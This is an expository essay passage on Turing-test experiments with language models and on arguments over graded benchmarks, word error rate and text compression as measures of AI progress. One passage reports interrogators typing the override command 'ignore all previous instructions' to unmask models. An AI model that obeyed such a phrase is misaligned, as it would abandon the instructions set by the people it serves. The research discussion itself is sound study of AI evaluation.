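In the 2026 experiment, Jones and Bergen predicted that interrogators would not beat chance against the models with a persona. This main hypothesis was of the kind that Hayes and Ford had warned against. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators could detect a machine at all. Random guessing would have given ELIZA half the games. It won 23 per cent, and in both groups the shortfall was far too large to be due to chance.

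This rules out the worst suspicion, but the control is fairly blunt. If interrogators either recognise ELIZA or guess at random, a win rate of 23 per cent means that they recognised it in 54 games out of 100 and guessed in the other 46, which is a lot of guessing against a program from the 1960s. Catching ELIZA also doesn't prove that they could catch a subtler machine.

Recruiting fewer people also makes the test easier to pass if a pass means only "not significantly below 50 per cent". Among the Prolific interrogators, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 31 to 53 per cent, so Jones and Bergen could not rule out that the interrogators were guessing, and by that standard the model passed with this group. With 300 games and the same win rate, the interval would run from about 36 to 48 per cent, and the model would have failed.

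Jones and Bergen therefore added a stronger hypothesis, that the machine would win significantly more than half its games. This is harder to show with few games, so a small sample no longer helps the machine. With the persona, GPT-4.5 met the stronger condition in both groups, while LLaMa-3.1 met it only with the Prolific participants.

### Longer conversations and a different result

The interrogator had only five minutes to divide between two chats. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting a fixed fifteen minutes. Conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Dolan (2026) reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, with the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

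Because the model also changed, it is unclear whether the extra time or the new model caused the drop from 76 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-5. LLaMa-3.1 is the better comparison, and it fell from 65 to 56 per cent with the same kind of participant. ELIZA fell from 27 to 17 per cent. More time seems to have helped interrogators somewhat, but they still identified the person no more than half the time against either language model.

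Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got a very different outcome. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 trials, so the model's win rate was 3 per cent. In the man-woman trials, which served as the human standard, only 16 of 37 interrogators were right, so the men's win rate was 57 per cent. By Turing's own standard the model needed to do about as well as the men, and it fell far short. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims of a pass were premature, and suggested that shorter time limits might explain the earlier successes.

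Time is probably not the main reason. In the study's own data, the length of a game had no detectable effect on whether the interrogator was right, and interrogators were right in all of the few games against the computer that ended within five minutes. The median game against the computer lasted about twelve minutes, which is shorter than the fifteen-minute tests that GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed.

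The choice of model and prompt looks more important. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4. They told it to be a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal language with frequent errors is an odd combination for an undergraduate, and quite unlike the slangy introvert persona that did so well in California. In other three-player experiments with older models, judges also detected the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. The New Zealand result is good evidence that this model fails with this prompt, but weak evidence that a later model with a better prompt would fail.

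Temtsin and colleagues supervised every participant in person, gave them a practice session and excluded students of computer science and philosophy, whereas Jones and Bergen's Californian players took part online. Jones and Bergen also ran no man-woman game, so they can compare their models with chance but not with a human impostor.

### The clues that people trusted

Interrogators rarely asked the kind of questions Turing imagined. In 61 per cent of the Californian games they made small talk about daily life or work, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12 per cent of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, presumably because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily reproduce such descriptions.

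The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried commands like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen were unsure whether these tricks worked or whether skilled interrogators just liked them. Interrogators also did well when they noticed that a player lacked knowledge "that any AI should know". Weintraub himself suggested typing gibberish in 1991, so the contest rules may have excluded one of the better methods.

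Misleading clues can hurt more than having no clues. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with GPT-5.2. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that the model would fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. Each of the 36 people who finished the game questioned a hidden person and the hidden model, read their answers side by side and chose the one they thought was human. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

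In the earlier work, part of the model's success may have been due to whoever wrote its persona. The researchers also addressed this problem by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to propose a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, is sometimes evasive and uses a little sarcasm. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible giveaway and may have helped the model.

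To score the game, Segersven and Henttonen used an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. It equals 1 if every judge is right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance, and −1 if every judge is wrong. Final verdicts given with the lowest confidence rating counted as undecided. There were 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03. The model won 16 of the 33 decided games, just under half.

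In 23 rounds, judges gave colloquial language as a reason to think a player was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player advised buying Bitcoin on turning 18, and the other, in relaxed and slightly ungrammatical Finnish, advised worrying less about other people's opinions. The judge took the second player for the human, but it was the model. The judges' rule is sensible for people, because language usually gives away outsiders who try to pass as members of a group, but it mostly failed with the model.

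The experiment was small and had no weak machine as a control. Given the spread of the results, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. The details are more convincing than the overall null result, and they show that judges were not simply guessing. Those who looked for technical weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong, while those who went by language were wrong far more often than right.

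### Reading a conversation and holding one

All these interrogators could choose their own questions. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues mostly removed that choice. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks: captioning pictures, associating words, holding a conversation, naming the main colour in an image, listing the objects in it and predicting where people look. Judges then saw one finished answer at a time and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. There were 72,191 such trials, with 1,916 human judges.

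*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* defines imitation detectability as the average of how often judges correctly identify human answers and how often they correctly identify machine answers. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect detection 1.0. In conversations, judges correctly identified humans 66 per cent of the time and machines 47 per cent of the time, so detectability was about 0.57. It was also 0.57 for captions, and 0.53 for word associations.

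Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. A judge who calls everything human gets 100 per cent on the human answers and 0 on the machine answers, which again averages 0.5. They checked that judges were not doing this. They also mixed in obviously machine-made answers to catch people who weren't paying attention, which was ELIZA's purpose in the California test.

The results changed when judges could ask questions. In a live version on a mobile phone, each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 together, and every judge identified both correctly. GPT-3.5's answers to sensitive questions sometimes revealed that it was an AI, and its replies differed in length and timing from messages typed on a phone. Zhang and colleagues then tested another model, LLaMA-3, with its safeguards disabled. Judges made some mistakes, though they did better as the conversation grew longer. So a score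 of 0.57 from reading transcripts is rather weak evidence of how a model would do under questioning.

The same research supports Hayes and Ford's warning about null results. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on examples of human and machine text. Without seeing the pictures, it recognised 72 per cent of the human captions and 83 per cent of the machine ones, compared with 67 and 46 per cent for people. On conversations, it matched people at recognising human authors and beat them at recognising machines, although it saw only single sentences. Its advantage in conversation disappeared when it judged a system it had not trained on, but the text clearly contained a difference that most readers missed.

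### What the win rate tracks

Win rates in the Californian experiment ranged from 17 to 76 per cent, and the gaps between systems were often larger than chance would explain. Hayes and Ford had complained that the game could test only for complete success. That was fair for machines that never won, but it doesn't apply to machines that win a third of their games.

The reasons scores change are harder to identify. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without any change to the model, a rise about five times the margin of error in the worked example. LLaMa-3.1 with a persona scored 20 points higher with Prolific participants than with undergraduates, who asked more questions about logic and mathematics and did better with nearly every line of questioning. The undergraduates may also have had more in common with the hidden humans, who were students at the same university.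 GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, and GPT-4.5 without a persona did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group. Both GPT models would score well above ELIZA on any sensible measure of knowledge or reasoning.

Playing a part well is arguably an ability in its own right. ELIZA could not have used the persona, and GPT-4.5 used it more effectively than LLaMa-3.1 did. A high win rate shows that a system can sustain a convincing character for several minutes, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about fraud. If the rate is low, it may be only because nobody has found the right instructions. Bergen suggested that the models could look human but were less able to work out what looking human requires. GPT-5.2 came up with its own Finnish persona, which suggests that newer models may be getting better at that too.

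A perfect imitator would win half its games, because interrogators would have no way to tell it from a person. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent. Interrogators could tell it from the people beside it, but they usually labelled the two the wrong way round. A machine can score above 50 per cent even against a perfect judge by giving only the most typical answers. A model's win rate might therefore fall towards 50 per cent as it became a more exact copy of an ordinary undergraduate, and a developer who treated a higher score as better would draw the wrong conclusion.

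In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". The Finnish results suggest, slightly more narrowly, that the win rate measures how well a system with a given prompt matches what a particular set of judges expects of a person in a chat. Segersven and Henttonen attribute any result to the model's competence in the setting, the prompt, the marks by which group members recognise one another, and the judges' knowledge of what AI can do. Their experiment can't show how much the language itself mattered, because they did not run the same game in English.

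The choice of human rival also matters. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to chance to be conclusive with so small a sample. The task also differed from passing as any human, because the system had to imitate a specific person.

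Win rates can measure progress between versions of a system only if the prompt, the rivals and the judges stay the same. Keeping the prompt and rivals the same is possible, if tedious, but judges' expectations will shift, as they did after ELIZA. Once enough Finns know that a language model can write relaxed, slightly ungrammatical Finnish, the same model with the same prompt should start to lose more often.

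## Arguments for and against continuous feedback

Many critics of the Turing Test wanted a measure more sensitive than a win rate and easier to repeat. They thought people who build intelligent machines need continuous feedback, meaning a score fine enough to show whether a small change made a system better or worse. Most AI research now depends on such feedback, but several well-informed people have argued that it misleads researchers.

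### Why small changes need a fine score

People usually improve complicated systems through many small changes. In speech recognition, for example, one engineer might remove faulty recordings from the training data, another might add words to the vocabulary, and a third might adjust a setting. Each change might remove 3 per cent of the remaining mistakes, too few for a user to notice, but twenty such changes would leave only about 54 per cent (0.97²⁰) of the original mistakes.

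Engineers can't tell in advance which changes to a program will help, and many make it worse. They have to try each change and keep those that work, which requires a test on which the old and new versions can get different results. If every version fails, or every version passes, the engineers learn nothing about which to keep. The objection that the Turing Test is all-or-nothing therefore implies a requirement for any replacement, which must separate systems at their current level and, because they keep improving, at every level between there and the goal.

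The test also has to be large. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A change that removes 3 per cent of its mistakes would lower the count to 97, but chance alone typically shifts the count by 9 or 10. Engineers would need tens of thousands of questions to detect such a small gain clearly, or somewhat fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

The argument also depends on the premise that a higher score means the system is nearer to the goal. Otherwise, keeping every change that raises the score would not be a good policy. Most opponents of continuous feedback reject this premise but accept the rest of the argument.

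### Twelve properties of a good test

In their 2007 survey, Legg and Hutter listed the properties they wanted in a test of machine intelligence and rated existing proposals against them. They admitted that some of the ratings were debatable.

| Property | What the test should do | Does the Turing Test have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Capture intelligence, not something related to it | Arguably |
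| Informative | Give a number, or several numbers | No |
| Wide range | Cover very low ability up to superhuman ability | No |
| General | Apply to anything from a fly to a learning program | No |
| Dynamic | Test learning and adaptation over time | Arguably |
| Unbiased | Favour no culture or species | No |
| Fundamental | Stay the same as technology and knowledge change | No |
| Formal | Have a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one | No |
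| Objective | Avoid relying on judges' opinions | No |
| Fully defined | Leave no part unspecified | Arguably |
| Universal | Avoid taking human beings as the standard | No |
| Practical | Run quickly and automatically | Arguably |

Some of these ratings are generous to the Turing Test, which needs a fresh supply of human interrogators and has no agreed length. Even so, it fails eight of the twelve.

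An engineer who wants continuous feedback mainly needs a test that is informative, objective, practical and wide enough in range to cover the next few years of progress. Requiring the test to work on flies serves a different purpose, which is to place animals, people and machines on one scale. These purposes can conflict, because a test that covers everything from a fly to a superhuman machine must contain many items that are far too easy or far too hard for any particular system, which makes it slow to run. Schools avoid this problem by setting different exams for different year groups.

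### Keeping the goal just out of reach

Some AI researchers looked at which contests had produced good research. They argued that a good challenge lies slightly beyond what current systems can do and lets entrants who fail find out why. They also thought organisers should hold it often and make it harder as entrants improve. Robot soccer is the usual example. Its organisers adopted a fifty-year goal of beating the human world champions, but the first tabletop games took place on an ordinary ping-pong table, so nobody had to build a special pitch. Each year a committee changed the rules to bring the game closer to real football, for example by removing special lighting.

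A robot soccer match, like an imitation game, ends in a win or a loss. The match result is informative because the teams have roughly similar ability, whereas a machine in the imitation game has always had to compete against a human. So a contest can give useful feedback without a finely graded score if the opponents improve at about the same rate as the entrants.

The same researchers thought a challenge should demand breadth before quality. They preferred a program that plays any two-person strategy game badly to one that plays only chess, however brilliantly, because it is much harder for a designer to find special tricks for every possible game than for chess alone. They also wanted automatic scoring where possible. Machine translation research sped up once programs could score translations, sometimes daily, instead of people slowly marking them by hand.

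Raising the difficulty every year keeps the feedback useful, but it makes results from different years hard to compare and conflicts with Legg and Hutter's wish for a test that never changes.

### Speech recognition and the word error rate

American research on speech recognition put the argument for continuous feedback into practice. In 1969 John Pierce, a prominent Bell Labs engineer, compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a speech programme in the early 1970s, then stopped for about ten years. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central. Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have got money at the time, at least in America. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot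 of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that the agency's programmes "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

Teams from different laboratories worked on a common task with shared recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then gave them new recordings and scored their transcripts by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here *N* is the number of words in a correct transcript made by a person. *S* counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), *D* counts deletions (missing words), and *I* counts insertions (extra words). The scoring program lines up the two transcripts in whichever way needs the fewest corrections.

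Suppose someone says "the first flight to Boston leaves at nine", and the recogniser produces "the first light to Boston leaves nine today". It has substituted "light" for "flight", deleted "at" and inserted "today". The spoken sentence has eight words, so these three errors give a word error rate of 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. A recogniser that adds many extra words can score above 100 per cent.

The rule needs no judge's opinion once the correct transcript exists. It also treats every word as an item, so an hour of speech supplies about nine thousand items. But it gives every word the same weight, so a recogniser that drops "not" from an instruction loses no more than one that drops "the".

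Word error rate let researchers measure progress from year to year in the late 1990s. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate on news broadcasts was 13.5 per cent, down from 16.2 per cent a year earlier. If the recordings were equally difficult, the best system made 27 fewer mistakes in every thousand words, a reduction of one-sixth. In a separate contest for systems that transcribed a recording in less than ten times its length, the best error rate was 16.1 per cent, about the same as that of the previous year's best system, which had no time limit.

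A pass-fail test would have hidden most of this. If word errors are independent, a recogniser with a 16.2 per cent error rate gets about 3 per cent of twenty-word sentences completely right, and one with a 13.5 per cent rate gets about 5.5 per cent right. Neither could be expected to transcribe a whole news bulletin without a mistake.

DARPA also moved on to harder material. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a chart covering 1988 to 2003, starts with read speech and a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Later tasks used vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, spontaneous speech, telephone conversations and news broadcasts. In 2002 NIST started another series, described in its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, that included both broadcasts and telephone conversations.

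A chart in *Babel Overview* (2011), from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, puts human transcription errors at 2 to 4 per cent and marks a "performance gap" between people and machines on conversational speech. A yearly yes-or-no test of whether machines could transcribe a conversation as well as a person would have given the answer "no" more than twenty times between 1988 and 2011. By 2017, teams at Microsoft and IBM had reported error rates close to those of professional transcribers on one standard set of telephone conversations.

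### A flying contest in 1492

Shieber, who refereed the 1991 Loebner contest, thought that scores of this kind could mislead people about the larger goal. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which the committee must award every year to whoever gets highest off the ground. The first winner wears big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so all the sensible competitors build bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee reports little progress in flight because everyone is still making springs.

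Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. Some of that work will matter to flight centuries later, but none of it gets anyone higher off the ground in 1493. Height is an objective, graded score, so the story is a direct argument against the premise that a higher score means a system is nearer to the goal. It suggests that a yearly contest rewards whatever adds a few centimetres by the deadline and draws people away from research that may add nothing for decades.

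Shieber also drew evidence from the Message Understanding Conferences, another DARPA-sponsored programme, which tested programs on ordinary written language. The tests had taken years to design, yet over several conferences the entrants moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates, because these did better on the narrow task. Shieber concluded that behavioural tests of intelligence were "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals". The second Loebner contest, in 1992, fitted this pattern, as Joseph Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the announced topic of men versus women.

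He accepted measurement in general, and thought speech transcription was a sensible task to test because researchers can score it without lay judges and adjust its difficulty to the edge of current technology. But he objected that any task easy enough for the machines of his day was too narrow to provide much evidence of intelligence. He wanted Loebner's money to go to an occasional prize, modeled on the Nobel prizes, for discoveries that experts thought important, even if those discoveries gave no advantage in a contest.

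Church (2017), himself part of the evaluation tradition, later made a similar complaint in *Emerging trends*. He wrote that publications had come to report "better and better numbers, but less and less insight".

### A pass-fail prize that worked

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-of-eight course. The test was pass or fail. In 1977 the pilot Bryan Allen completed the course in the Gossamer Condor, which Paul MacCready's team had built.

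Shieber gives two reasons for the prize's success. First, it had a clear purpose, to draw people into a field where nobody was working, and by 1977 several teams were flying substantial distances. Second, the task lay just beyond the technology of the day. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the limits of the human body, so they had to combine existing knowledge but needed no new basic science. A prize offered too early can fail. In 1912, when an award-winning human-powered flight covered one metre at a height of ten centimetres, a Paris newspaper offered a prize for flying to Versailles and back, and nobody ever won it.

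A third reason is probably that Kremer's competitors could measure their own progress, even though the prize gave no partial credit. A team whose aircraft flew 200 metres in spring and 300 in summer knew that it was improving, and flying further was clearly a step towards completing the course, so the prize only had to set the goal. Loebner's competitors had no comparable measure. A program that fooled three judges instead of two might have been better at conversation, or its author might have found a better excuse for its odd replies.

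So Kremer's prize is not evidence against continuous feedback, but it shows that the feedback need not come from the official test. A pass-fail goal can work well if people already know how to measure their progress toward it.

### Climbing a hill towards the sky

Even an accurate score may be little evidence of whether a method can reach the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, made this argument against the whole field in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He took the name of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had noticed that AI researchers treated an early success as a first step and assumed that further steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky with every step, but that is no reason to think that more climbing will get them there.

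When a monkey climbs a tree to reach the moon, its altitude is an objective, precise and easily measured score. The score rises as the monkey climbs and can be used to compare it with other monkeys. But it does not show that the tree will end, and the skills that got the monkey to the top are no use beyond it. If AI research is like this, continuous feedback will reliably identify the best of the existing methods but never lead to the different kind of method that AI requires. Dreyfus went further and held that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

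Ben Goertzel, who spent years trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a person's broad abilities, doubted partial scores for a different reason. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suppose that a mind needs ten components that support one another. With all ten, it has human-level intelligence. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. A research team could then have built most of the components and still have a system that does almost nothing.

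Simple arithmetic shows how this might happen. Suppose each of the ten components works at some fraction of full quality, and overall performance is the product of those fractions. If every component is at 80 per cent, performance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent it is about 35 per cent. This alone would not make graded scores useless, because performance still rises with every improvement, and a sensitive enough test would detect the rise.

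Goertzel and Wigmore also make a stronger claim. They suggest that for any particular task, someone can build a simple special-purpose program that beats the unfinished general one. Components that have to cooperate are more complicated and harder to build than components that work alone, so a half-finished general system has the added complexity without the benefit. They thought two-thirds of an AGI might be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain. A benchmark would then always favour the special-purpose program, and anyone who followed the scores would abandon the general system long before it was finished.

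They admitted that they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of partial progress. Readers who commented on the essay proposed large collections of varied tasks, which a single trick could not solve. Goertzel replied that different ways of weighting the tasks would rank different systems first. He had proposed school-style tests for unfinished systems (Goertzel, 2008), while warning that incremental progress was much subtler to assess than final success. Several years later, Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic" than measures of finished systems.

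### How the predictions have fared

Results since then have mostly supported continuous feedback. No program in the Loebner contest ever earned the silver medal. Large language models eventually did far better at the imitation game. Their developers had not built them to win it, and had improved them using graded scores, mainly a score for predicting text.

Language models also developed in a way that Goertzel and Wigmore thought unlikely. Early ones were poor at many tasks, and later ones were better at most of the same tasks. The second claim described an early stage fairly well, since special-purpose programs for translation or answering questions beat the first general models. But the general models kept improving by measurable steps until they overtook many of the special-purpose ones, which the theory had ruled out. Goertzel had similar doubts about text compression, where he expected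 moderate gains to come from tricks and thought intermediate progress might not be possible. The steady improvement of text prediction is strong evidence against that.

Shieber's record is more mixed. He was right that the Loebner contest would not lead to conversational machines. He also expected many small results to lead, at some unpredictable time, to a dramatic demonstration, which is roughly what happened. But he was too pessimistic about narrow tasks. Speech recognisers contain a component that estimates which word is likely to come next, which in the early 1990s might have looked like an engineering trick for reducing errors. Large language models do the same job on a much larger scale. Some work on narrow tasks turned out to be an early step towards conversational machines, but nobody in 1994 could reliably have told which.

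Opponents of continuous feedback have some evidence. In 1992, an official at the US National Security Agency worried that the speech groups were all using variations of one statistical method, and that the evaluations might be steering them towards whatever was easy to evaluate. The large gains of the 2010s came from deep neural networks, which developed from an approach that had scored below the standard method on the main speech tests for years. A researcher who strictly followed the yearly scores would have abandoned that approach. But when it worked, the shared tests showed its advantage clearly, and other groups adopted it quickly. Graded scores help researchers choose between existing systems, but are much less helpful in deciding how long to keep working on an approach that scores poorly.

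Dreyfus's logical point still stands, because no score can show that a method will keep working. But his conclusion that there was no reason to see progress towards AI has held up poorly. AI has advanced much further than he expected, and anyone who repeats his argument today has to put the limit of progress beyond systems that can already do many of the things he doubted.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Computers became far more powerful over the same decades, which would have helped researchers whatever tests they used. The Loebner contest is a poor comparison because almost all its entrants were amateurs with little money. A falling error rate on one set of recordings also does not guarantee a useful product. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that some recognisers with impressive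 benchmark results struggle when people use them for other purposes.

Few researchers now dispute that partial progress can be measured, but researchers still disagree about which measurements count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, criticises existing benchmarks for missing much of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of abilities a general system should match and a way to evaluate systems on each. Combining the results into a single number brings back Goertzel's problem of how to weight them.

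## Text prediction as a graded test

In 1999 the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney proposed a replacement for the imitation game that needs no interrogator. A program stores a long English text in as few bits as possible, with a smaller result earning a better score. The proposal makes sense only because a program must predict text well to compress it well.

### Turning predictions into code

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same program for predicting text. Both have seen the words "Roses are", and the program considers four possible next words. The two can agree on short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones.

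| Next word | Probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| white | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| pink | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| dead | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

If the next word is "red", the sender transmits a single 0. The receiver runs the same program, gets the same table and looks up the word. Both then run the program on "Roses are red" to get a table for the word after that. Halving a word's probability adds one bit to its code, so a word of probability *p* has a code of log₂(1/*p*) bits. These codes average 1.75 bits per word, compared with 2 bits if all four codes were the same length.

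Real probabilities are rarely exact halves and quarters. Arithmetic coding handles this by encoding the whole text as one message. Each possible first word occupies a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, so "red" might run from 0 to 0.5 and "white" from 0.5 to 0.75. The possible next words divide up the chosen word's stretch in the same way. After the last word, the remaining stretch has a length equal to all the chosen words' probabilities multiplied together, which is the probability *p* of the whole text. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside this stretch. Each halving of the stretch adds about one binary digit, so the text needs about log₂(1/*p*) bits. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* states that the code comes within one bit of the best possible length.

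The conversion also works in reverse, so every compressor is implicitly a predictor, even if its programmer didn't intend it to be. A compressor that stores a sentence in 20 bits has in effect given it a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Predicting text well requires several kinds of knowledge. A program that gives "roses are red" a shorter code than "roses are rod" or "roses red are" has to capture something about spelling, grammar and flowers. Speech recognisers need the same knowledge, because "recognise speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost alike but only the first is a likely phrase.

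### Cross-entropy, bits per character and perplexity

Cross-entropy is the average number of bits a model needs to encode text. If *P*(*x*) is how often each possible message *x* really occurs and *Q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *Q*(*x*)

A model whose probabilities are exactly right reaches the lowest possible average loss, which is the entropy of the text. Any error in the probabilities raises the average loss, and confident errors raise it most. When the model assigned a probability of 1 per cent to what came next, the loss is 6.6 bits. At one in a million it is about 20 bits, and at zero it is infinite.

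Dividing the total bits by the number of characters in the text gives bits per character. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their developers usually report cross-entropy per token. Perplexity is two raised to that number. A model that needs 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Many researchers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) but not the perplexity.

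### How well people predict English

Claude Shannon, who worked out the relation between probability and code length, also measured how well people predict text. In an experiment he published in 1951, people saw part of a text and guessed the next character until they got it right. They chose from 27 characters, the letters of the alphabet and the space. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) sets out the mathematics.

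People can't say what probability they give to each letter, but the number of guesses they need is informative. Suppose someone replaced every character in a text with the number of guesses it took. An identical twin who always guessed in the same order could recover the text from those numbers, so the text can't contain more information than the numbers do. This gives an upper limit on the entropy *H* per character, and Shannon derived a lower limit too:

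Σ *k*(*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₊₁) log₂ *k* ≤ *H* ≤ −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of characters that took exactly *k* guesses. If someone needed one guess for 80 per cent of characters, two for 10 per cent, and three and four for 5 per cent each, the entropy would lie between 0.50 and 1.02 bits per character. Shannon's result for English was 0.6 to 1.3. The range is wide because the order of the guesses shows which letter a person thought most likely, but not how much more likely than the others.

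The information theorists Thomas Cover and Roger King dealt with this in 1978 by making people bet. Before each character, a player divided all their money among the 27 possibilities. The stake on the right character paid back 27-fold, and the player lost the rest. Spreading the money evenly would only break even, so any growth came from good predictions. If *S* is the size of a player's fortune after *n* characters, starting from 1, then

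*H* ≤ log₂ 27 − (log₂ *S*)/*n*

Since log₂ 27 is about 4.75, a player who multiplied their money about elevenfold with each character would show that the entropy is at most 1.3 bits, the figure Cover and King reported.

The betting game confirmed the top of Shannon's range without raising the bottom, which is shakier. Liu points out that Shannon's lower limit holds only if the guesser is the best possible predictor. If a string of 0s and 1s alternated perfectly, someone who deliberately guessed wrong first would always need two guesses, and the formula would give at least 2 bits per character for a string with no information in it. Other researchers repeated Shannon's method in 1955 with more books and longer passages. By Liu's account, they found that 60 to 80 per cent of English is redundant, which works out at roughly 0.95 to 1.9 bits per character. (Liu gives 0.7 to 1.3, apparently after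 mixing up nats and bits.)

Mahoney thinks 1.3 is too high, because people overrate unlikely events and so waste money on them in a betting game. Mahoney ran Shannon's game with computer models whose entropy was known and estimated the true figure at about 1 bit per character. Capital letters and punctuation add about 0.25 bits. The human baseline for predicting English is therefore around 1 bit per character, but half or double that would not be very surprising.

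### Beating the human without matching people

Mahoney made his main argument for his test in a one-page paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, which compares how a machine can win the imitation game with how it can get the best compression score.

Mahoney's judge decides that the less surprising player is the human, and measures the surprise of an answer of probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*). If the judge knows that people give one answer to a question 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, a real person's answers surprise the judge by 0.88 bits on average. A machine that always gives the common answer surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so it wins, although people do not always give that answer.

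In compression, the machine must predict people's answers. If it assigns the common answer a probability of 90 per cent, it needs 1.10 bits per human answer, compared with 0.88 for a machine with the correct probabilities.

| Machine's probability for the common answer | Judge's average surprise at the machine's answers (bits) | Machine's cost to encode a human answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
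| 70% (same as people) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0.51 | Infinite |

Compression is most efficient when the machine matches people exactly, but the judge's surprise keeps falling as the machine becomes more typical. This may be one reason for win rates above 50 per cent, like GPT-4.5's in the Californian experiment. The game is even easier for the machine if the judge has a poor idea of how people answer.

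Mahoney's judge is rather naive, though. After thirty questions of this kind, a player who had never given the rarer answer would look suspicious. A better judge would also consider how a machine would answer, and ask whether a human or a machine was more likely to have produced the whole conversation. Liu calculated how many answers such a judge needs. On average, each human answer provides evidence equal to the number of bits the machine needs to encode it, minus the human entropy. For the 90 per cent machine that is 1.10 − 0.88, or 0.22 bits. Odds of ten to one require log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the judge needs about 15 answers from the human. If the difference per answer were half as large, the judge would need twice as many answers.

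In this model, a machine that predicts human text slightly better can play the imitation game slightly longer before being identified, so prediction gives a graded version of the game. Using results from a large public chat game in 2023, Liu estimated that real judges need 5 to 14 times as much text as the model's ideal judge. Liu then predicted that GPT-4 could write about 150 words before being identified, and that a model able to write a 4,000-word scientific paper without being identified would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. The cost estimate assumed that developers would only scale up the same kind of model, which Liu thought a poor way to reach human-level AI. Developers have since added other methods, so the estimate is not much of a guide to the systems of 2026.

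### What the better compressors had learned

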